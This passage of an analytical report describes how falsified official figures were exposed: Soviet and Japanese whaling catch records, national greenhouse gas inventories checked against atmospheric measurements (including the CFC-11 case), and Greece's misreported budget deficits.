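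Soviet reports left out about 17 of every 18 humpbacks killed in the Antarctic. Soviet fleets killed almost 25,000 humpbacks south of Australia and New Zealand in 1959–61, and the shore whaling stations in both countries had to close. In the eastern North Pacific, Soviet catches in the 1960s devastated a right whale population that was already small. A later study estimated that population at about 30 animals. According to *Distribution of Soviet catches of sperm whales* (Ivashchenko, Brownell and Clapham, 2014), the illegal killing of female sperm whales probably still slows the species' recovery in the North Pacific.

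False catch figures also mislead the scientists who assess whale stocks, because they use past catches to estimate how large a population was before whaling. Suppose a survey finds 1,000 whales after a few years of heavy hunting, too short a time for births to matter much. If the records show 3,000 kills, an assessor will conclude that about a quarter of an original 4,000 whales are left. If the fleets really killed 30,000, the original population was about 31,000 and only 3% of it is left. An assessor who relies on the false records will set far too low a target for recovery and may allow hunting to resume too soon.

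### Why nobody stopped it

Norway proposed putting international observers on whaling fleets in 1955. The commission printed the text of an agreement in its report for 1965, but no observers sailed under the scheme until 1972. Ivashchenko and colleagues blame the delay partly on resistance from several members, notably the Soviet Union.

The members had good reason to suspect that fleets were breaking the rules. Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016) point out in *Stretching the truth* that in 1965 the commission itself recorded "massive evidence" of large-scale violations of the minimum length for sperm whales. The commission named no country and did not describe the evidence. One clue was that Japan and others were getting relatively little oil per whale, which suggested that many of the whales were undersized. The commission took no action. In 1983 three scientists questioned the lengths that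 Japan had reported for North Pacific sperm whales, and again nothing happened.

Without observers, nobody could show which fleet was cheating. Everyone could see that the Australian and New Zealand stations had closed, but the bureau's figures omitted most of the Soviet humpback catch that caused the closures. Some members may also have preferred not to investigate, since a government that suspected its own fleet of overstating whale lengths had little reason to demand that anyone measure another country's catch. There is no direct evidence for this motive, but the commission behaved similarly over quotas. Members negotiated unrealistically high limits with relative ease, and the commission repeatedly failed to acknowledge signs that whale populations were shrinking, so legal whaling also did a great deal of damage.

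### What the observers changed and what they missed

Under the International Observer Scheme of 1972, observers from other countries sailed on factory ships. They had the right to watch operations freely, check the species, size, sex and number of whales, and see all records on request. At least some reports became accurate. The lengths of North Pacific sperm whales that the Soviet Union reported for 1973 and 1974 are identical to those in its secret reports.

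In 2009 the biologist Yuri Mikhalev and two colleagues told the commission that the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* fleet had gone on falsifying its catches of minke whales, though people had assumed for many years that the observers had ended the fraud. The ministry calculated its production target from a table of weights that made no allowance for thin or rotten animals, so legal catches of average whales could fall short of it. To meet the target, crews killed three whales and reported two larger ones. They called the unrecorded animals "green whales". They also recorded "air whales", which nobody had caught, to balance the figures for an area or for total products. Mikhalev and his colleagues thought other Soviet fleets had probably done the same.

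The observers on Soviet fleets all came from the Japanese whaling industry, and Japan was buying whale meat from those fleets at the time. According to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, when a catcher boat's crew had killed a protected whale, they would radio ahead to the factory ship. The crew there would invite the observer inside for a drink while the whale was cut up, which took only about half an hour. Soviet fleets killed at least 17 blue whales in the first year of the observer scheme. Some observers took part in the deception. They would ask for the "score" and accept the answer "3-2", which meant that the crew would record three undersized whales as two legal ones. Even an honest observer had to sleep, and because there was only one on board, the deck was sometimes unwatched.

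### How the records came to light

In November 1993 Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to Russian president Boris Yeltsin, told an audience of 1,500 scientists at a conference on marine mammals that the Soviet Union had been whaling illegally around the world since 1948. The foreword to *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, a memoir by the Soviet whale biologist Berzin, likens the speech to a national confession.

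After Yablokov's disclosure, biologists still had to recover the missing figures. The rules required research institutes to destroy the whale passports within a few months, usually by burning, once scientists had written their reports. Tormosov thought this an unacceptable waste of data and secretly kept more than 57,000 passports, mostly from the *Yuri Dolgorukiy* fleet. They gave a complete record of that fleet's 15 years of whaling. Other biologists had also preserved secret material, and together they corrected most of the record for the Southern Hemisphere. The North Pacific record took longer to correct. Many of the reports for that ocean turned up in a state archive in Vladivostok, and the revised totals appeared in 2013.

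Like defectors from secret weapons programmes, the biologists had inside knowledge, but the full story came out only after the Soviet state had collapsed. By then the fleets had stopped whaling, so other governments could only correct the record. Although most of the truth eventually emerged, the chance of detection in time to deter false reporting was therefore close to zero before 1972.

### Testing Japan's figures

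Several Russian scientists whom Ivashchenko interviewed told her that the Japanese had also falsified their catch data (Morell, 2015, *Japan Falsified Whale Hunting Data in 1960's*). *Examination of the reliability of catch statistics* (Kasuya, 1999) had already found that Japan's coastal sperm whale figures were unreliable in numbers, length and sex ratio, and in 2002 a retired whaling station manager admitted that the stations had regularly falsified their data. But nobody had produced private records from the Japanese factory fleets.

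Ivashchenko and Clapham realised the true Soviet data could serve as a benchmark. Until 1972 the minimum length for a sperm whale caught by a factory fleet was 11.6 metres, which few females reach. If Japanese and Soviet fleets hunted the same species in the same waters, similar proportions of the females they caught should have been at least that long. The two researchers tested this in the North Pacific, and then in the Southern Hemisphere using the records Tormosov had saved. The table gives the share of females at or above the old minimum before and after observers arrived.

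| Waters and years | Females, Japan | Share at least 11.6 m | Females, Soviet | Share at least 11.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Pacific, 1968–69 | 1,568 | 97.3% | 12,578 | 6.6% |
| North Pacific, 1973–74 | 821 | 11.7% | 4,366 | 2.7% |
| Southern Hemisphere, 1960–71 | 5,799 | 98.1% | 5,536 | 2.8% |
| Southern Hemisphere, from 1972 | 1,665 | 9.1% | 4,153 | 4.1% |

In the last row the Japanese figures run to 1979 and the Soviet figures to 1975, when the *Yuri Dolgorukiy* stopped whaling.

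Hunting effort does not explain the gap. For the North Pacific, Ivashchenko and Clapham divided the number of legal-sized females caught by boat-days, which are the number of catcher boats multiplied by the days on which they caught sperm whales. In 1969 Japan reported 952 such females in 1,494 boat-days, or 0.64 per boat-day, about nine times the Soviet rate of 0.07. The Soviet crews were not passing up large whales, since big animals helped them meet their targets.

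The fleets also overlapped closely in one area of the eastern North Pacific in August 1969. Two Japanese fleets reported catching 461 females there over 14 hunting days, 454 of them legal. The Soviet *Slava* fleet caught 250 females there that month, eight of them legal. In the Southern Hemisphere, where males and females tend to live at different latitudes, both countries caught nearly all their females north of 50° south.

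The Japanese figures look wrong even without comparison to the Soviet ones. In the Southern Hemisphere before 1972, 88.5% of the females had reported lengths between 11.6 and 12.0 metres. Lengths in a real population spread more evenly around an average, as they do in the true Soviet data and in Japan's own data after 1972. Japanese crews could conceivably have thrown small whales back and reported only the large ones, as a historian has claimed they did with other species. That would raise the legal share, but it would not put nearly nine-tenths of the catch within a range of less than half a metre. Whalers everywhere sometimes added a little to the length of a whale that a harpooner had misjudged, but such mistakes could not account for nearly the whole catch.

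It is less clear how much of the change after 1972 was due to the observers. Ivashchenko and Clapham credit the scheme, but the commission also lowered the minimum length to 9.2 metres that year. A crew that caught a 10-metre female no longer had to lie about it, so the reported lengths might have become more realistic even without observers. The drop is good evidence that the earlier lengths were false, but weaker evidence that one observer per ship could stop a fleet from falsifying its reports.

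The tests also do not show what else the Japanese fleets changed. Toshio Kasuya, who worked on the factory ships as a biologist, believes the reported numbers and sexes were probably right but the lengths and the reproductive status of females were not. He also says biologists on board were not allowed to measure the whales. If the crews exaggerated only the lengths, the reported whales should have yielded more oil than the fleets produced, and it is not known how the fleets dealt with this discrepancy.

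Joji Morishita, a Japanese delegate to the commission, told *Science* that he welcomed scientific work to correct past catch reports, and stressed that he was speaking for himself. According to Morell, Morishita seemed to think the 2015 study showed only that "there was misreporting by the USSR in the past". A Greenpeace spokesman said the Japanese delegation had responded similarly when Ivashchenko presented an earlier version to the commission. That response does not rebut the study, which used the Soviet Union's secret records rather than the false figures it sent abroad. Some Japanese scientists have questioned those records too, arguing that no factory ship could process so many whales in a day. Ivashchenko and colleagues reply that Soviet crews often took only the blubber and discarded the rest. Clapham and Ivashchenko advise scientists not to use the Japanese sperm whale data in population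 assessments.

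## Checking greenhouse gas inventories against the atmosphere

Scientists can estimate some countries' greenhouse gas emissions without asking their governments, because the gases mix into air that drifts across borders, where other countries can sample it. A government can't destroy this evidence, whereas outsiders could correct the Soviet whaling figures only because a few biologists had secretly kept the true records. How well the method works varies greatly by gas. It exposed secret production of a banned chemical in China, but so far it offers little protection against a country that understates how much coal or oil it burns.

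### How an honest inventory goes wrong

An inventory multiplies each activity by an emission factor, so an error in either carries through to the total. A country that has 1,000 gas wells and uses a standard factor of 2 tonnes of methane per well per year will report 2,000 tonnes. If 20 of the wells have broken valves and leak 100 tonnes each, the true total is 980 × 2 + 20 × 100 = 3,960 tonnes, almost twice the reported figure.

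Nobody in this example has lied, but a ministry that knew about the broken valves could file the same 2,000 tonnes, and expert reviewers could not tell the difference. Sending engineers to measure a few wells may not help either. If they test 30 wells chosen at random, there is about a 54% chance they will miss all 20 leaking ones and confirm the factor of 2.

India's emission factor for livestock, for example, was probably too low. Deng, Ciais and colleagues (2025) note in *Global greenhouse gas reconciliation 2022* that India's inventory used default methods from 2006. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change revised its methods in 2019, and the revised methods give livestock emissions 48–60% higher than the 2006 ones.

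Governments also find their own mistakes. Industrialised countries, which the climate convention lists in its Annex I, file an inventory every year and recalculate earlier years as their methods improve. UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2024* (2026) records that 41 of them changed their 1990 figures this year. When land use is excluded, the change was below 1% for 35 of them. With land use included, Finland and Iceland each lowered their estimates of 1990 emissions by about 13%. Some countries revised upwards and others downwards, as one would expect of honest corrections.

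### How an atmospheric inversion works

An atmospheric inversion estimates emissions from measured gas concentrations and winds. The concentration measurements come from ground stations, flasks of air, or satellites such as Japan's GOSAT, which measures the gas in the whole column of air beneath it. Scientists start with a prior estimate, a map of the emissions they expect before they look at the measurements. They use a transport model, a computer simulation of the winds, to calculate the concentrations those emissions would produce at each place and time. They then adjust the emissions to bring the calculated concentrations closer to the measured ones.

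Many different maps could explain the same measurements, so the answer also has to stay reasonably close to the prior. Worden, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Top-down benchmark of US methane inventories reveals regional discrepancies in activity-based estimates*, describe the usual cost function, which the inversion makes as small as possible. Reduced to one country's total emissions z, it is

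C(z) = (y − F(z))² / σ² + (z − z₀)² / s²

Here y is the measured concentration, F(z) is the concentration that the transport model predicts for emissions of z, and σ is the uncertainty in comparing the two. The prior estimate of emissions is z₀, with uncertainty s. The first term grows as the predicted concentration moves away from the measured one, and the second grows as z moves away from z₀. In a full inversion, z is a map with many grid squares and matrices replace σ² and s², but the trade-off is the same.

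Suppose a government reports methane emissions of 10 million tonnes a year, and scientists use this as their prior estimate, with an uncertainty of 3 million. In their atmospheric transport model, each million tonnes of annual emissions raises the concentration at a downwind station by 2 parts per billion. The station measures 30 parts per billion above the background, with an uncertainty of 4, which on its own implies emissions of 15 million tonnes, with an uncertainty of 2 million. Averaging the two estimates, each weighted by the inverse square of its uncertainty, gives about 13.5 million tonnes, well above the government's figure.

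Now suppose that there are few stations and the skies are usually cloudy, so the uncertainty of the measurement rises from 4 to 18. The best estimate falls to 10.5 million tonnes. A careless reader would say that the atmosphere had confirmed the government's report, when the inversion had mostly returned the number that went into it. Worden and colleagues give the general relation, leaving out random errors:

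ẑ = z₀ + A(z − z₀)

In this equation, z is the true emissions, ẑ is the estimate, and A measures how strongly the estimate responds to the true emissions. A is 0.69 in the first example and 0.1 in the second. Anyone using an inversion as evidence for or against a government needs to know A as well as the estimate.

### Where inversions break down

The circular prior is also a problem in practice. Most of the methane inversions that Deng and colleagues collected took their prior for fossil fuels from EDGAR, a global database that draws on national inventory reports. Modellers also ran inversions with a prior from GAINS, which estimates emissions independently. For Russia, switching to GAINS raised the estimate by 45% in the satellite inversions and by 75% in the ground-station inversions.

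The choice of method can determine whether the atmospheric estimate is above or below the inventory. Inversions that use EDGAR as the prior put total US methane emissions about 10% below the official inventory. Worden and colleagues adjusted each inventory for the influence of the prior and the uneven satellite coverage before comparing it with the GOSAT results. They found more methane from oil and gas than the EPA had reported, especially in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana, and 1–2 million tonnes a year more from livestock. Since experts still disagree this much about a country with many instruments, a 10% discrepancy elsewhere is weak evidence that the inventory is wrong.

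Methane from natural sources such as swamps is hard to distinguish from methane that leaked from a pipe. On Russia's Yamal Peninsula, gas fields and wetlands lie close together, and an inversion may assign the emissions of one to the other. Emissions from neighbouring countries are also hard to separate. Most global models divide the world into squares more than one degree wide (about 110 km at the equator), so Deng and colleagues had to treat the Persian Gulf states as a group. Kazakhstan lies downwind of Turkmenistan, so a coarse model may attribute Turkmenistan's leaks to Kazakhstan.

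Sparse stations make it hard to check inventories of nitrous oxide, which comes mostly from farm soils. In an earlier study by the same group, the median inversion estimate of US emissions for 2005–2015 was 42% below the inventory. An updated set of inversions reduced the gap to 4%. Several tropical countries appear to under-report, plausibly because the standard emission factors come mainly from measurements on temperate farmland. But the inversions differ so widely that Deng and colleagues conclude they cannot "falsify" most national figures for this gas.

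### What the methane comparisons found

Some of the methane gaps are too large for such uncertainties to explain easily. The table shows results from Deng and colleagues, who compared inventories filed by February 2023 with inversions through 2020.

| Country or group | Source of methane | Inversions compared with inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Persian Gulf states | Fossil fuels, 2010s | 8–9 times as high |
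| Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan | Fossil fuels, 2010s | Twice as high |
| Bangladesh | Agriculture and waste, 2001–12 | Nearly twice as high |
| India | All human sources, 2010–20 | Over 50% higher |
| Pakistan | All human sources, 2010–20 | Over 50% higher |
| Mexico | All human sources, 2010–20 | About the same |
| China | Fossil fuels, 2010s | 24–35% lower |
| Venezuela | Fossil fuels, 2010 | About 75% lower |

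Deng and colleagues attribute part of the Gulf gap to very large methane leaks, which each release more than 20 tonnes an hour and usually last less than a day. These leaks are like the broken valves in the earlier example, but much larger. Most countries leave such leaks out of their inventories because they are hard to quantify.

The age of the reports may matter as much. Oman had reported only for 1994, Iraq only for 1997, and Qatar only for 2007. Deng and colleagues had to fill in the missing years from whatever reports existed to get a regional total, so their comparison is partly between emissions in the 2010s and reports from the 1990s. A government can therefore appear to be grossly under-reporting its emissions just because its last report is twenty years old.

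China and Venezuela reported more fossil methane than the inversions showed, the opposite of what one would expect from a government hiding emissions. Deng and colleagues have no clear explanation for Venezuela's gap. They mention the collapse of its oil output under sanctions, but most of that happened after 2015, so it can't explain a gap in 2010.

### Whose forest counts

Two accurate estimates can also disagree because they measure different things. Lamb, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Differences in anthropogenic greenhouse gas emissions estimates explained*, trace most of the disagreement over global totals to the definition of human-caused emissions from land.

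A government counts all the emissions and removals on "managed land" in its national inventory, and it largely decides which land qualifies. The term can cover national parks and forests where the state only fights fires. Suppose a country has 10 million hectares of forest, and each hectare absorbs 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If the government calls 4 million hectares managed, it reports a removal of 8 million tonnes. If it calls the whole forest managed, it reports 20 million. Both reports follow the rules, even though the forest absorbs the same amount in either case.

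Much of the absorption happens because rising carbon dioxide makes trees grow faster. Climate modellers usually leave this effect out of the human total and count only the direct results of clearing, logging and replanting. In 2014–2023, land removed about 3.7 billion tonnes a year from the air under the inventories' definition, but added about 5.2 billion under the modellers' definition. This gap of 8.9 billion tonnes explains most of the difference between the first two totals below.

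| Convention | Annual emissions, 2014–23 (billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) |
|---|---|
| National inventories | 44.4 |
| Models of future emissions | 54.5 |
| Studies of what is warming the climate | 56.4 |

National totals leave out another 1.1 billion tonnes from international aviation and shipping, and often omit military fuel use. Governments may also treat wildfires as natural disturbances and exclude both their emissions and the carbon absorbed by later regrowth, as Australia and Canada do.

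A reviewer therefore has to apply the same definition to both figures before suspecting a country of misreporting. Deng and colleagues restricted their inversions to managed land and adjusted for carbon that leaves a country in rivers, crops and timber. The results for the United States and the European Union then agreed fairly well with the inventories. For Russia, the inversions based on ground stations gave a sink of about 480 million tonnes of carbon a year in 2011–2020, compared with 180 million in the inventory. For Canada, they gave a sink of about 130 million tonnes a year, compared with almost zero in the inventory.

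Both countries would look better if they reported the larger sink, so concealment is an unlikely explanation. Canada's treatment of fires and outdated growth curves for its forests are more likely explanations. Deng and colleagues ask governments to publish maps of the land they call managed, which would leave much less to dispute.

Even so, both methods gave almost the same world total for managed land, a little over half a billion tonnes of carbon a year. Large national discrepancies had offset one another, much as invented catches of fin and sei whales offset unreported catches in the Soviet totals.

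### Carbon dioxide from fuel

The global inversions did not test fossil carbon dioxide emissions. Deng and colleagues subtracted a fixed estimate of fuel and cement emissions from each result and attributed the remainder to land. For industrialised countries, that estimate came from the governments' own inventories. If a ministry understated its diesel by a tenth, as in the first example of this report, the method would leave the diesel figure uncorrected and attribute the missing carbon dioxide to a slightly weaker forest sink.

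The inversions described above take fuel emissions as given, so they can't check official fuel statistics, which can change by large amounts. The Standard's *China's new carbon metrics erased half of emissions growth* describes an analysis by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group. China's earlier figures on carbon intensity, or emissions per unit of economic output, implied that its emissions rose 14% from 2020 to 2025, while the latest figures imply 7%. The difference is about 700 million tonnes a year, roughly what Germany emits, and it could let China meet its 2030 commitments while its emissions grow. A change of method can be legitimate, but outsiders would need the underlying energy data to judge this one.

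### Energy methane and satellite alerts

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, publishes a yearly estimate of methane emissions from oil, gas, coal and other energy use. The 2025 estimate was about 80% higher than the total countries had reported to the UN, according to a passage quoted in Nucleation Capital's *IEA's Global Methane Tracker 2025*. The gap was smallest in Europe, where countries report regularly and some producers measure their emissions. IEA's *Methane data and transparency continue to improve* puts the total at more than 120 million tonnes a year, which implies that governments had reported about 67 million.

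The next edition found little change. Its estimate for 2025 was 124 million tonnes, according to Outlook Business' *Global Methane Emissions Stay High in 2025 Despite Climate Pledges, Says Report*. The IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* attributes more than 85 million tonnes of fossil-fuel methane to the ten biggest emitters, led by China, the United States and Russia, and warns that uncertainty remains high.

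It also ranks Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates fairly well for methane leaked per unit of oil and gas produced, while Turkmenistan and Venezuela rank worst. This fits the suspicion that old and missing reports inflate the gap between reported and estimated emissions in the Gulf. A country that produces a lot of oil and gas can leak a small share of it and still emit far more than the amount listed in a 1990s inventory.

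Missing reports also explain much of the gap for coal. New Energy World cites an estimate by Ember, an energy research group, that coal mines emitted 34.7 million tonnes of methane in 2023. Countries had not reported 89% of it to the UN for that year, mainly because the few countries that emit most of it rarely report.

The IEA's methane figures are partly estimates. Its *Global Methane Tracker 2026 Documentation* describes using inversions of data from TROPOMI, an instrument on a European satellite, for countries with usable satellite readings on at least 50 days of the year. For other countries, the agency relies more on estimates of how leaky their equipment is likely to be.

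Satellites that detect individual plumes avoid several weaknesses of the inversions. Analysts can trace a plume to a specific facility, such as a compressor station, so they don't have to divide its emissions between countries or separate them from those of wetlands. In 2022 the UN's methane observatory launched an alert system that uses more than 30 satellite instruments to notify governments of very large leaks. Some governments have had the leaks repaired, but the observatory describes the overall response rate as relatively low. The detection probability p for these leaks is now quite high, at least in clear weather and on land, but a government that ignores an alert usually loses very little.

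### How scientists caught the CFC-11 producers

The clearest case of undeclared production that scientists have detected by measuring the atmosphere involves CFC-11, an ozone-depleting greenhouse gas once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing it by 2010, and countries reported that they had almost stopped by 2006.

CFC-11 emissions can be checked against the atmosphere because, as Lamb and colleagues point out, fluorinated gases have no natural sources and disappear only through chemical breakdown. Scientists can therefore calculate emissions from how much gas breaks down and how much the amount in the air changes. If 100 tonnes break down in a year and the amount in the air falls by only 40 tonnes, then 60 tonnes were emitted. Some emissions were expected, since old foam and refrigerators leak for decades, but they should have been falling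 slowly.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 at remote stations had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012, but that the decline then slowed by about half. Using their simplest model, they estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%.

Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere, rather than new production, could have accounted for up to half of the apparent rise in CFC-11 emissions. Demolishing old buildings would also release CFC-11 from their insulation, but the increase didn't look like a release from old stocks. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which suggested a northern source. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall together with other industrial gases. New, unreported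 production somewhere in eastern Asia seemed the most likely explanation.

Within weeks, investigators were asking factories about CFC-11. Eighteen companies in ten Chinese provinces told the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used it in foam because it was cheap and worked well. The group published these accounts in *Blowing It* in July 2018. Reporters from the *New York Times* heard similar accounts in Shandong province.

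The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues, also writing in *Nature*, located much of the source. They used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two island stations that are often downwind of China. CFC-11 concentrations spiked when the wind came from certain directions. An inversion of these data showed that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly around Shandong and Hebei. That rise accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. The rest may have come from places with no station nearby, but no one has identified its source.

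China's government said it did not tolerate illegal production. It ordered nationwide inspections, closed some illegal operations, and tightened control of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. The sites and stocks it reported finding were small compared with the thousands of tonnes entering the air each year. Even so, Montzka's group reported in 2021 that annual global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their 2008–2012 level. A companion study led by Sunyoung Park, using the Korean and Japanese stations, found a matching drop in eastern China.

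The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement worked, and it is hard to think of another reason for so sharp a fall. But the violators were probably private firms trying to save money, and the Chinese government may have known little more about them than other governments did. It had little stake in cheap foam, so the concealment value v was low for the party that signed the reports. A government that had built the factories for its own purposes would have had much more reason to resist.

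Detection was also slow. About five years passed between the rise in emissions and the first paper on it, and locating the source took another year. Finding the location depended on two stations that happened to be in the right place. Emissions from a similar factory in a region without stations might have shown up in the global figures without ever being traced to their source.

The measurements also did not show how much CFC-11 the firms had made, because most of the gas stays in the foam for years. Estimates of how much the illegal production added to the gas stored in foam ranged from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes. If producers had kept the gas in sealed tanks, atmospheric measurements would not have detected it.

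### The reports that never arrived

Until 2025 the United States was among the most dependable reporters. The EPA posted a draft inventory in January of that year and took comments until March, but it never published the final version, according to ALL4's *2025 Annual U.S. Greenhouse Gas Inventory*. It was the first year without a final inventory since 1997. E&E News' *EPA stopped tracking emissions so this university stepped in* reports that the agency never explained why it didn't publish one.

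The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had finished the inventory but withheld it. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, requested it under freedom-of-information law and posted the records it received. CBS News' *The EPA didn't release its annual U.S. greenhouse gas emissions report* also drew on the unpublished data. The inventory thus reached the public through a domestic law, and the climate convention gives other parties no comparable way to obtain it.

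In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the convention. The withdrawal takes effect in February 2027, according to EDF (2026), so the country still had to submit an inventory by 15 April 2026. By 7 August the UN secretariat had received 42 inventories from Annex I parties, 38 of them on time. Russia's came ten weeks late. The secretariat's table showed no submission from the United States. Its headline figure, a 31% fall in these countries' emissions since 1990, therefore leaves out the largest emitter among them.

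The University of Maryland published a substitute on the day of the deadline. *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States* (Desai, Camobreco and colleagues, 2026) covers 1990–2024 in a form comparable with past EPA inventories, and states that it is not an official submission. It should be a reasonable stand-in for now, but a university can multiply activity data by emission factors only if somebody keeps collecting the data. The EPA plans to exempt 40 of the 41 industrial sectors whose large facilities have to report their emissions (E&E News, *Trump admin silent as UN deadline passes for reporting GHG emissions*). If it does, outside estimates will get worse as well.

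Filing under the Paris Agreement has been patchier, though it is improving. Only 86 of the 195 parties filed their first biennial transparency report by the deadline at the end of 2024, according to *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement*, a working paper from Germany's Öko-Institut. Three weeks later the count was 90, according to the UNFCCC's *90 Parties Submit First Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025). Pingault and Martius (2025) found in *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* that 105 parties had filed by 27 February 2025, and that the 90 that had not were all outside Annex I.

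Not all of the 90 were in breach, because the least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion (UNFCCC, *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*). The compliance committee counts only mandatory reports, which is presumably why its figures are lower. Its figure was 92 in September 2025 (UNFCCC, *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms*). By July 2026, 105 parties had met their mandatory reporting requirements (UNFCCC, *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee*, 2026).

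The new reports give scientists much more to check because, for most developing countries, they contain the first official figures for every year in a series. Earlier comparisons relied on a few scattered years. *National greenhouse gas budgets reconciliation 2025* (Deng, Ciais and colleagues, 2026) adds the new figures to the team's database and extends the inversions to 2024. The second round of reports is due by 31 December 2026.

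## Falsified government statistics in Greece and Argentina

For years, Greece published false budget deficit figures and Argentina published false inflation figures. Deficits and inflation can't be measured with physical instruments, but outsiders held records that could be used to check the figures. A hospital's suppliers know what it owes them, a bank knows what it has lent, and anyone can look up shop prices. Because those prices are public, Argentina's critics could use them almost at once. The EU officials who reviewed Greece's accounts had no right to see most of the records they needed.

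### What Greece stood to lose

To adopt the euro, a country must keep its government deficit to no more than about 3% of gross domestic product (GDP). Greece joined in 2001 and could then borrow almost as cheaply as Germany. Its debt was larger than its annual GDP, so each percentage point off the average interest rate eventually saved it more than 1% of GDP a year. Accurate deficit figures would have put that saving at risk, first by delaying entry and later by triggering the excessive deficit procedure, in which other EU governments press a country to borrow less. In *Look out for No. 1*, Harford (2011) thinks it unlikely that Greece would have got in with more rigorous statistics.

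Twice a year, each EU government sends its deficit and debt figures to Eurostat, the European Commission's statistical office. In 2004 a newly elected Greek government audited the accounts it had inherited. The table, based on the Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010), shows the deficits Greece reported before and after the audit, as a share of GDP.

| Year | Reported in March 2004 | Reported in September 2004 | Part of the change due to military spending |
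|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 1.9 points |
| 2001 | 1.4% | 3.7% | 1.2 points |
| 2002 | 1.4% | 3.7% | 1.7 points |
| 2003 | 1.7% | 4.6% | 0.7 points |

All four deficits exceeded the limit, although they had originally been reported as safely within it. Under EU accounting rules, a government counts military equipment as spending when the supplier delivers it. Greek officials had told Eurostat that they had full information on deliveries, but this information was confidential, and only a small part of the equipment was ever recorded in the accounts. Greece also overstated the surplus of its social security funds by €2.8 billion over three years. Its debt figures left out the interest that had built up on bonds that paid nothing in their early years. Correcting this omission alone raised the debt by 3.4–4.5% of GDP.

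The 2004 audit missed a currency swap that Greece had arranged with Goldman Sachs in 2001, at an exchange rate different from the market's. Suppose a government owes $10 billion, which is €11 billion at the market rate of €1.10 per dollar. A bank agrees to convert the debt at €0.90 per dollar. The government then records a debt of €9 billion and repays the other €2 billion through higher payments to the bank over the following years. The €2 billion is in effect a loan that the government's debt figures omit. Greece did not declare an off-market swap from 2001 until Eurostat asked about all such deals in February 2010, according to American Banker's *Eurostat Wants More Access to EU Gov't Accounts*.

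### The deficit for 2008

In April 2009 Greece reported a deficit of 5.0% of GDP for 2008, and Eurostat accepted the figure. In October, shortly after another change of government, Greece raised it to 7.7%. The table shows where the extra €6.3 billion came from and how the European Commission assessed each item in January 2010.

| Item | Added to the 2008 deficit (€ million) | Commission's judgement |
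|---|---|---|
| Unpaid hospital bills | 2,600 | Wrong method for 2,500 of it |
| Transfer to an electricity company's social security fund | 710 | Major doubts about the revision |
| Tax revenue | 650 | Probably an error of method |
| Social security funds and local government | 600 | Explanation insufficient |
| Interest owed | 450 | Deliberate misreporting |
| Closed extra-budgetary accounts | 300 | Deliberate misreporting |
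| Transfer to a privatisation agency | 230 | Probably an error of method |
| Debts taken over under guarantees | 218 | Unwillingness to follow the rules |
| Cancelled swaps | 210 | Deliberate misreporting |
| Treasury accounts | 192 | Not yet possible to assess |
| Other items, including EU grants | 152 | No single judgement |

The three items marked as deliberate (interest, closed accounts and cancelled swaps) total €960 million, about 15% of the revision, and are hard to excuse. By March, the debt office had calculated the correct adjustment for interest, €495 million, but the General Accounting Office, part of the finance ministry, entered €45 million instead.

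The hospital bills are less clear-cut. A survey had found about €3.3 billion of unpaid bills for 2005–08, but the national statistical service recorded only €2.3 billion, an understatement the Commission also called deliberate. The new finance ministry then told the service to add €2.5 billion to the deficit for 2008 alone, without offering evidence for assigning it all to that year. The service objected, and its head contacted Eurostat repeatedly that week to complain of political interference. A government that has just taken office has a reason to assign old bills to its predecessor's last full year, so the correction of a false report can also be biased.

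### What Eurostat could inspect

Eurostat monitored Greece more closely than any other member state. From 2004 it made ten visits about the deficit data and published five formal reservations about their quality. It could ask how Greece had calculated a figure, and the government was supposed to provide documents to justify it. But its in-depth visits were for exceptional cases and could not go beyond "the purely statistical domain". The European Commission describes Eurostat's power to check figures from outside the official statistical bodies as almost nil. That included figures from the finance ministry, which Greece had not designated as one of those bodies although it compiled the central government's accounts and all the debt figures. The rules were written on the assumption that governments would cooperate in good faith, so they made no provision for deliberate misreporting.

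Before accepting the April 2009 figures, Eurostat asked about the hospital debts. Greece sent documents in which the health ministry certified that the reported amounts were those the government recognised. The certification may well have been true, but it did not establish what the hospitals owed. An auditor could have checked that against the hospitals' invoices.

Greece had also carried out most of a plan it had agreed with Eurostat to improve its methods. The Commission concluded that even full compliance would not have prevented the deliberate misreporting of 2009, because the plan dealt only with methods. The Commission had asked for audit-like powers in 2005, but the member states approved a weaker version. The Commission conceded that stronger powers would have reduced the risk of false figures but not removed it.

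### How the 2009 deficit reached 15.4%

The figure for 2009 changed even more than the one for 2008.

| Date | Deficit for 2009, % of GDP | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 3.7 | Government plan |
| 21 October 2009 | 12.5 | Revised plan |
| Early 2010 | 12¾ | Estimate |
| 22 April 2010 | 13.6 | Reported result |
| 15 November 2010 | 15.4 | Result validated by Eurostat |

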